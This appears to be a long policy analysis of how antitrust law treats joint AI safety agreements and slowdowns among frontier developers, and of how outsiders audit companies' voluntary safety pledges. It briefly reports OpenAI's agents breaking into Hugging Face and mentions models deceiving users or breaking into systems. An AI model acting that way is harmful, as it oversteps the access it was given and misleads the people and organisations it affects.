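Rivals have much more freedom when they ask a government to restrain them. The Supreme Court established this in two cases, holding that joint lobbying doesn't break the Sherman Act even when its purpose is to damage competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through groups that pretended to be independent, and had persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that truckers wanted. In *Pennington* (1965), small coal companies complained that large ones and the miners' union had lobbied the Labor Department for a minimum wage that small mines supplying a federal power agency couldn't afford.

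Petitioning immunity, named Noerr-Pennington after the two cases, therefore covers the behaviour critics of AI regulation dislike most. OpenAI and Google could legally join in asking Congress for testing rules in the hope that start-ups couldn't afford them, even though this would be regulatory capture. The July staff letter's request to the US government, which MLex (2026) reproduced, is a petition in this sense.

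The immunity covers companies' joint requests to government but not what they do in the market while they wait for an answer. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court found the boycott illegal per se, although the lawyers wanted a change in the law and many people thought they deserved the money. AI companies that jointly stopped releasing models until Congress passed a safety bill would be in the same position.

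Private standards bodies don't qualify as governments either. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes and many states adopt as law. A company proposed allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said they had only been influencing future laws, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests in the result and no duty to the public.

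SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have to take that case seriously. The Court accepted that safety standards can be good for competition if a standards body bases them on expert judgement and has procedures that stop interested members from biasing them. If SAFA's founders used their votes to write a rule that open-weight developers couldn't meet, they could not use Congress's later adoption of the rule as a defence.

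Government approval also gives companies less protection than it appears to. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave no immunity because only Congress could grant it. The White House accord includes a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) calls this a paradox because the government brought together companies that were already defendants in the class action and offered them no immunity for what they would do.

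### The September class action

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and filed their complaint on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for one of these services.

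The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals accepted it in their posts the same day. Legal 500 reports that Musk shared the essay about an hour after it appeared. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. They don't object to companies slowing down individually, or asking for regulation or even an exemption from competition law. They also think the danger is real. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

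The posts are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. "Dario is right" could refer to almost anything in a long essay, and Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". But in his full post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), "we will do the same" refers to admitting independent evaluators, which doesn't restrict what OpenAI can sell. According to the essay, some kinds of coordination would need government support because they were legally difficult. Anthropic can cite this to show that it wasn't proposing to go ahead without permission.

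The plaintiffs will answer that *Interstate Circuit* didn't require precise terms, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been talking privately about safety since the summer. Such talks are a common plus factor. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs will want to see what the companies said about release dates while discussing a standards body.

The complaint also uses the letter "Pacing the Frontier" to argue that the coordination began months before the essay. The letter helps the plaintiffs a little because it shows that staff at several companies thought slowing down alone would be too damaging, which gives the companies a motive to do it together. But employees signed it as individuals, and it asked a government to act. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court let judges admit evidence of lobbying if it helps explain other conduct, so a jury could still see the letter. It would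 be weakest as evidence against SpaceXAI, whose staff were not among the listed signatories.

An agreement between rivals to restrict output is illegal as soon as they make it, even if they never carry it out, but the customers suing can collect damages only if they also prove an actual loss. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. Its six-week training delay, announced on 30 November, is better evidence of slowing, though Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own decision.

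Even a small loss per customer could lead to large damages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers each received a service worth $1 a month less for a year. Their total loss would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. A company that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning such a case may still prefer not to sign the next joint statement.

None of the four companies had answered the allegations publicly by 19 September. Koenig (2026) reported for Law360 that SpaceXAI then tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, a private hearing outside the courts, and that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. The judge refused to separate the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling keeps the four companies in one case but doesn't decide whether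 they made an agreement.

News outlets had reported no motion to dismiss by early December. The companies will probably file one, since it would let them challenge the alleged agreement before they have to hand over documents. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that usually sides with business, surveyed technology cases and reports that courts examine complaints closely at that stage. If this complaint survives, the companies will have to defend a case about slowing down together while also fighting the November state-court suit, which seeks to stop them from developing new models altogether.

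### Which statements are risky

The table ranks five hypothetical statements by their legal risk under US law, from lowest to highest. The ratings are rough because no court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers.

| What the companies say together | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress should require safety tests before release." | Very low | Petitioning immunity covers it |
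| "We will warn each other about attacks on our models." | Low | It concerns technical threats, not prices or output |
| "We will all publish results on the same tests." | Low to moderate | It helps buyers, but the tests can shut out competitors |
| "None of us will release a new model before 1 March." | High | It limits what customers can buy |
| "Each of us will cut the computing power we use for training by a third." | Very high | It limits output and innovation for as long as it lasts |

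A joint request to Congress is immune from competition law as long as it is only a request. If the companies add that they will follow the proposed rule together until Congress acts, that commitment is a private agreement and has no immunity.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, and that it is a useful model for reports of AI incidents and weaknesses. The statement doesn't settle whether companies may discuss the pace of development or release dates. An engineer can safely tell a rival about a flaw in a shared software library, but adding that the fix will delay the next model until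 May would reveal information about future output.

Sharing can also harm those who are left out. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Madhavi Singh criticised Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix security flaws. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and the members included CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Singh thought a court might see this as a group boycott. That seems a bit harsh, since Anthropic was trying to keep hackers from using the model, but it could easily reduce the objection by publishing the criteria for membership.

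Shared tests carry more legal risk when somebody else enforces the results. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas industry association had refused to approve a company's burner, and the gas suppliers in the association wouldn't provide gas for burners without its approval. The Supreme Court allowed the company to sue. An AI standards body could face a similar lawsuit if its members included cloud providers that agreed not to host models that had failed its tests. Publishing the scores and letting customers draw their own conclusions would be much safer.

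Agreeing on a release date looks like an ordinary restriction of output, although a very narrow agreement might be defensible. Security researchers often keep quiet about a flaw until an agreed date so that everyone affected can fix it first. Two developers who held back one hacking feature for three weeks to allow such fixes would have a much better case than two who held back a whole generation of models.

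A pause in training is hardest to defend, though how hard depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, others stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that anyone will stop. If they sign a contract, there is a high risk that it is automatically illegal. They could instead all hire the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

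Most of the features that make a pause work also make it legally risky. To be sure of each other, companies need firm commitments, notice to rivals, inspections and penalties for leaving, and a lawyer who wants to prove an agreement looks for the same things.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 avoid much of the problem because each company sets its own risk threshold and decides for itself when a model has crossed it. Drafters can copy this structure by having each company say what it will do regardless of what the others do. These statements have to be true, because claiming independence won't help a company whose emails show that it was waiting for a rival to go first.

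### The dispute over a waiver

Soon after Amodei asked in an essay for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, OpenAI said it didn't need one. Altman wrote that the company wouldn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting work, and Lehane said the same about the talks with Anthropic and Google. Lehane compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

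The two companies were partly talking about different things. Lehane was defending talks on safety, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* distinguished from a broader agreement to slow or halt development. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also wanted developers to limit the inputs to AI progress, including training compute and the use of AI to improve AI. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But his firm also told clients, according to Legal 500, that the rule of reason is a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation. So Lehane is probably right about testing and threat reports, and Amodei is probably right about pacing.

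Current and former enforcers were mostly unsympathetic. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination would protect them from challengers. He called it "moat-digging". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden and disagrees with Ferguson about a good deal, also thought existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

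The Justice Department was more welcoming. In April the acting head of its antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said it wanted a strong American AI industry but was also watching for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 17 September his successor, Stanley Woodward, said the department might update the 2014 guidance to cover AI and would meet any frontier lab that asked. No lab had yet asked, which is surprising for companies worried about the law, though only five days had passed since the essay. By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

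Regulators can decide not to sue, but they can't stop customers or state attorneys general from doing so. Only Congress can grant full immunity. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. He feared they would collude and stifle competition.

Two other senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed a much smaller exemption. It would protect companies that share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Bloomberg's source said the bill now included it. The proposal would reduce the legal risk of sharing information, which is already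 the safest kind of cooperation. It would give Lehane more reassurance than he had asked for, but it wouldn't solve Amodei's problem because it wouldn't permit an agreement to slow training.

Opponents of an exemption rightly worry that companies that write rules together and can't be sued for it could easily write them to keep out newcomers. But if the law already allows legitimate safety work, as Khan and Kanter say, official guidance confirming this would have little downside. Felstead wants such guidance because doubt alone can put companies off. A general counsel may spend years in court for approving a useful meeting but suffers no consequences for advising against it.

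### Routes that already exist

Before it acts, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plans in writing, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department used a fast version of this process to clear cooperation between medical suppliers on protective equipment and medicines. Singh recommended the process for Project Glasswing, and thought the department could use it to set limits on what the members exchange and for how long. Private plaintiffs can still sue, although a judge may find the department's reasoning persuasive. The department reviews only proposed conduct, so a letter could help SAFA, which doesn't exist yet, but can't help with the posts of 12 September.

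Congress passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 to protect bodies that write technical standards. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project is also liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus.

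SAFA has three large founders and has not yet decided on other members, so it would need to change considerably to meet those conditions. The act also protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so a plaintiff could still sue Google. It does not cover agreements on prices or on dividing a market. An older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers similar benefits for joint research, and companies could use it for a shared laboratory that studies misaligned models. Holland & Knight considers that statute only partial protection for pacing agreements.

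Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows something close to Amodei's waiver. The government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against competition suits, including private ones. Officials have to attend the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. It is unclear whether a slowdown would count as national defence, and an administration that wants American labs to outpace China's might not want to test the question.

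The agencies may also write new general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into a replacement. Comments closed in May, and the agencies had still published no new text by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Several of the comments dealt with AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, asked the agencies to confirm that standards and safety testing would ordinarily fall under the rule of reason. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, defended an old rule that presumed a collaboration to be legal if its members together held no more than 20% of the market. That rule would help a group of start-ups but not OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose combined share is surely far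 higher, and it never applied to agreements that are illegal per se. Those three companies need an example in the guidance that resembles their own plans. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare in March that the agencies could at least promise to judge good-faith safety research by its effects.

### European Union law

A joint statement from California can also break European law if it affects customers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example, so it describes a training slowdown more directly than the Sherman Act does. Article 101 also covers looser coordination. If a company receives a rival's confidential plans and says nothing, the authorities may presume that it took them into account. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

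Article 101 has a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The European Commission's guidelines are favourable to voluntary standards that anyone can help write and use. A common test could meet these conditions, but it would be hard to show that a long pause leaves real competition in place.

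In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement about cleaning diesel exhaust. They had discussed the technology at regular technical meetings with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission accepted that much of this cooperation was legitimate, but objected that the carmakers had also agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers who agree on a minimum level of safety should therefore ensure that each remains free to exceed it.

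## Checking whether signatories kept their word

Outsiders can compare a published joint statement with what its signatories do. The six companies in the White House accord face their first deadlines on 31 December 2026. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have already audited the pledges of 2023 and 2024, and the problems they ran into are likely to recur.

An auditor can do much of the work before looking at any company:

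1. Split the text into promises that have a yes-or-no answer, and leave out sentences that promise nothing.
2. Decide what evidence would show that a company kept each promise, and by what date. An auditor who puts this off will be tempted to fit the standard to the company.
3. Look for the evidence, and record whether the company did what it promised, failed to do it, or hasn't disclosed enough for anyone to tell.
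4. Compare the signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or with their own conduct before they signed. Some companies keep a promise only because they were going to do the same thing anyway.

### One Seoul promise, step by step

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents setting out how they measure and limit severe risks from their models. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists what a framework had to contain. The promise has five parts, and checking each one requires different evidence.

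| Part of the promise | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 | A dated public document in the company's name |
| Set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable | Thresholds precise enough for two outsiders to agree on whether a model has crossed one |
| Explain how the company will stay below them | Named safeguards for each threshold |
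| Don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Records of the company's decisions, which are usually internal |
| Be open about how the company carries all this out | Public reports on particular models |

Only the first part is easy to check. A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from at least ten of the sixteen original signatories, and one from Magic, a start-up that joined later. Mistral was among the original signatories not listed.

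Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before the pledge, so it can't have prompted them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit opened. Six companies are unlikely to have finished a policy in the same ten days by chance, so the deadline almost certainly led some of them to publish sooner, or to publish at all. Comparing signatories with companies that didn't sign, such as DeepSeek, is less useful, because a company that already planned to write a framework was more likely to sign.

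xAI shows why the auditor should set the standard in advance. It met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. Someone who hadn't decided whether a draft counts could score xAI either way. It seems fairer to call xAI late, since a draft that covers no existing model doesn't restrict anything the company is doing.

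The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is the most important of the five and the hardest to check. If none of a company's models has crossed a threshold, the company has had no chance to break the promise, and the auditor should record it as untested rather than kept.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's commitments got a more public test in 2025. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro for anyone to use free of charge, but published no safety test results. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a short model card, its usual form of safety report, on 16 April and a fuller version on 28 April.

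In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its word (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Their open letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (PauseAI UK, 2025), calls the release a failure to honour the Seoul commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling the commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

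The two sides were partly arguing about different promises. The accusation covers at least three:

- *Testing the model before release.* Google said it had done so, and nobody has produced evidence that it hadn't.
- *Publishing the results.* Google took 22 days to publish a summary and 34 days to publish the details. The Seoul text requires public transparency but sets no deadline for reports on individual models.
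- *Explaining how outsiders, such as governments, took part.* In April Google didn't answer questions about this, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). By August it had named the UK institute, though its statement didn't make clear whether the institute had tested the model before release.

So Google could truthfully say that it had done the tests, but its critics were also right that it had kept the public waiting. The critics have the better argument on publication. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google had promised reports for all significant public releases, with no exception for experimental ones, and a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. But neither text set a deadline for publishing, so the delay was not a clear breach, although the lawmakers had good reason to complain.

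Google was probably publishing more about its tests than Meta or xAI at the time. DeepMind was the natural target for British politicians because its headquarters are in London. An auditor who looks only at companies that attract complaints will miss those that disclose so little that nobody notices a delay.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic audit so far in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all sixteen companies that had accepted the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the original text, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

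| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The paper's text gives Adobe's score as 37%, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. Apple signed at least ten months after the others, so it had less time to publish anything.

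Small differences in this table mean very little. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and they agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. Since they gave points about half the time, they would have agreed in about half the cases by chance. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 cases and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams". OpenAI's lead over Google comes from two indicators, which a different pair of researchers could easily have scored the other way. The 40-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere is more reliable.

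The scores also varied a great deal by promise.

| Promise | Average score | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of them got the points anyway |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Every company got a point for belonging to the same government consortium |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
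| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, some perhaps because they keep security measures secret |

The 53% for information sharing is the average of four indicators, which range from 100% for joining a forum to 12.5% for sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared such information. The paper also gives an average of 22.9% for model weights, which can't be right. If eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67%, the average can't exceed 21%.

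A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have protected its weights well without describing how, so its score is a minimum. If the points awarded are correct, the companies had done between 53% and 100% of what the indicators cover.

That range is much narrower for some promises. A company has to advertise a reward for reporting flaws, or nobody will claim it, so a score of zero is good evidence that the company had no such scheme. A zero is also good evidence that a company broke a promise to publish something. OpenAI missed five indicators. Two required it to report its model's limitations and appropriate uses, and OpenAI broke that promise unless the researchers overlooked a document. A third, a programme to detect threats from insiders, could exist without the public knowing.

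Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done to meet each commitment, for instance six months after signing. This would be a very small burden for an honest company. It would also allow many commitments now rated "not disclosed" to be rated "done" or "not done".

The study can't show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because every company in it had signed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the others 41%, but the members are large developers that would probably have tested their models and published reports without a pledge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what they committed to.

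### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, regularly has a panel of experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and none of the nine companies did better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02 and received the same C as Google DeepMind, despite scoring 0.27 higher.

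The grades in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), don't show which companies kept a joint pledge. Only some of its 37 indicators, which span six areas, correspond to anything the companies promised together. Four concern safety frameworks, where the grades run from B- to F. Another nine cover current harms, where reviewers raised the industry's move into military work as an emerging concern. A company could lose marks in that area without breaking any commitment it made in Seoul.

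The failing companies include two that signed the Seoul commitments, Mistral and xAI, and one that didn't, DeepSeek. That is a good reason not to treat a signature as a mark of quality. It doesn't show that the commitments had no effect, since nobody knows what Mistral or xAI would have done without them.

The index is more useful for following one company over time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This matters for Seoul because the joint text lets each company choose its own thresholds, so a company can loosen a threshold and then truthfully say that it has never crossed it. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of every framework as first published and assess each later change separately.

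### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

Nobody has yet compared AI companies that signed a pledge with a good sample of similar companies that didn't. Economists have made this comparison for the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but for years it didn't expel any.

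Andrew King and Michael Lenox's 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. They therefore compared a large fertiliser plant with other large fertiliser plants.

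Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the researchers' scale. The gap was statistically clear but small, since yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4 points. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer clear, partly because few firms joined or left in those years. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

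Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. Auditors who looked only at members would have credited the programme with a trend that was stronger among non-members.

King and Lenox also found that companies with higher emissions than others in their sector were more likely to belong. They suggested that membership helped hide poor performance by making it harder for outsiders to tell a careless company from a careful one that had signed the same code.

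Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) had more data and found a worse result. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for dirtier companies' tendency to join, they used influences on membership that shouldn't directly affect a plant's emissions, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent non-member. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this was roughly equal to losing four years of progress.

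Members may have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same period range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. AI companies may likewise keep promises to protect model weights, their most valuable property, more reliably than promises that mainly benefit others.

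In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes, and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, members needed third-party certification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use outside checks, and that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

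*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) also found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted. The outside auditors in the White House accord could have the same problem if they check that a company has controls without testing how its models behave.

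The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. US law requires large chemical plants to report their emissions every year, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes a yearly count of how often each developer's models deceive users or break into other systems. The accidents that worry people most are also rare, so ten years without one might reflect good safety work or luck. On the other hand, six AI companies are easier to watch than the chemical association's roughly 180 members.

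### How nuclear operators police each other

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that works. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the owners of other plants realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

INPO combines several kinds of pressure. Its teams inspect plants, grade them and recommend changes, so a badly run plant embarrasses its managers in front of their peers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspections when it sets premiums, so a poor inspection costs money. INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can take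 away a plant's licence. It once got the two top executives of a plant's owner removed by passing damaging information to the Commission.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Operators also benefit directly, because well-run plants have fewer emergency reactor shutdowns, which cost around $10 million each even in simple cases.

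Economists measured Responsible Care's effect by comparing members with non-members, but nobody can do that for INPO because it has no non-members. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of the government's tighter rules after Three Mile Island. Still, most experts who have studied INPO think it made plants safer, and it has nearly everything that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s: outside inspectors, a financial penalty and a regulator that can close a plant. Responsible Care added outside inspectors in 2005 but not the other two, and its members' emissions didn't noticeably change. This suggests that inspection works best when somebody has the power to act on the results, though two industries are too few to prove it.

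AI companies would find INPO difficult to copy:

- Most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly and charged prices set by the state, so they lost little by helping each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and competition law limits what they can tell each other.
- Insurers had decades of experience with reactors and other heavy industry. They have no record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to calculate a premium.
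- No US agency licenses frontier models, so an AI version of INPO would have nobody to report a dangerous company to.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible starting point but says it has a very long way to go. The paper recommends that governments require developers to buy insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer owned by the developers. An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), says the constant threat of government action helped nuclear self-regulation work. AI companies' reputations also depend on one another, but perhaps less than reactor owners' do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, customers could switch to Claude.

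Even INPO is struggling to recruit newcomers. Camacho reported that, of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the new firms were founded by technology entrepreneurs, and some see membership as more red tape. One of the new firms, Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, does hope to join. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce federal inspections. But if INPO works because of the regulator behind it, it is a mistake to use INPO's record to justify weakening that regulator.

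### Comparing promises with lobbying

A company can keep all its promises and still work to stop them from becoming law. The oil industry did this before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed eleven people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the industry's trade body had favoured voluntary safety practices for years while resisting a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system. The government imposed the rule only after the blowout. Many of the companies already worked under similar systems in the North Sea, so they can't have thought the idea unworkable.

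An auditor can test AI companies in the same way by comparing a pledge with a bill and asking whether the company objects to a duty it has already accepted, to the penalty for breaking it, or to the particular government that would enforce it. Only an objection to the duty itself contradicts the pledge. But a company that finds some reason to oppose every enforceable version probably cares more about keeping the commitment voluntary than about fulfilling it.

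In August 2024, three months after promising at Seoul to publish a safety framework, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to write and follow a safety protocol. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Its opposition didn't plainly contradict its promise, because the bill also contained provisions that nobody had agreed to at Seoul, including legal liability and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

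A narrower bill, SB 53, followed in 2025. It was much closer to the Seoul text, and Anthropic endorsed it that September, but OpenAI did not. In August, Lehane had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a testing agreement with the federal government. California would have kept the duty but left others to enforce it, and the federal agreements were voluntary at the time.

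By September 2026 OpenAI was supporting a California bill on AI auditors and asking Congress for mandatory rules. This is a real change, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to make it in public. But it came after the federal government had begun to delay product launches, which made settled rules more attractive. The auditor bill also puts duties mainly on auditors, so it would burden OpenAI less than SB 1047 would have.

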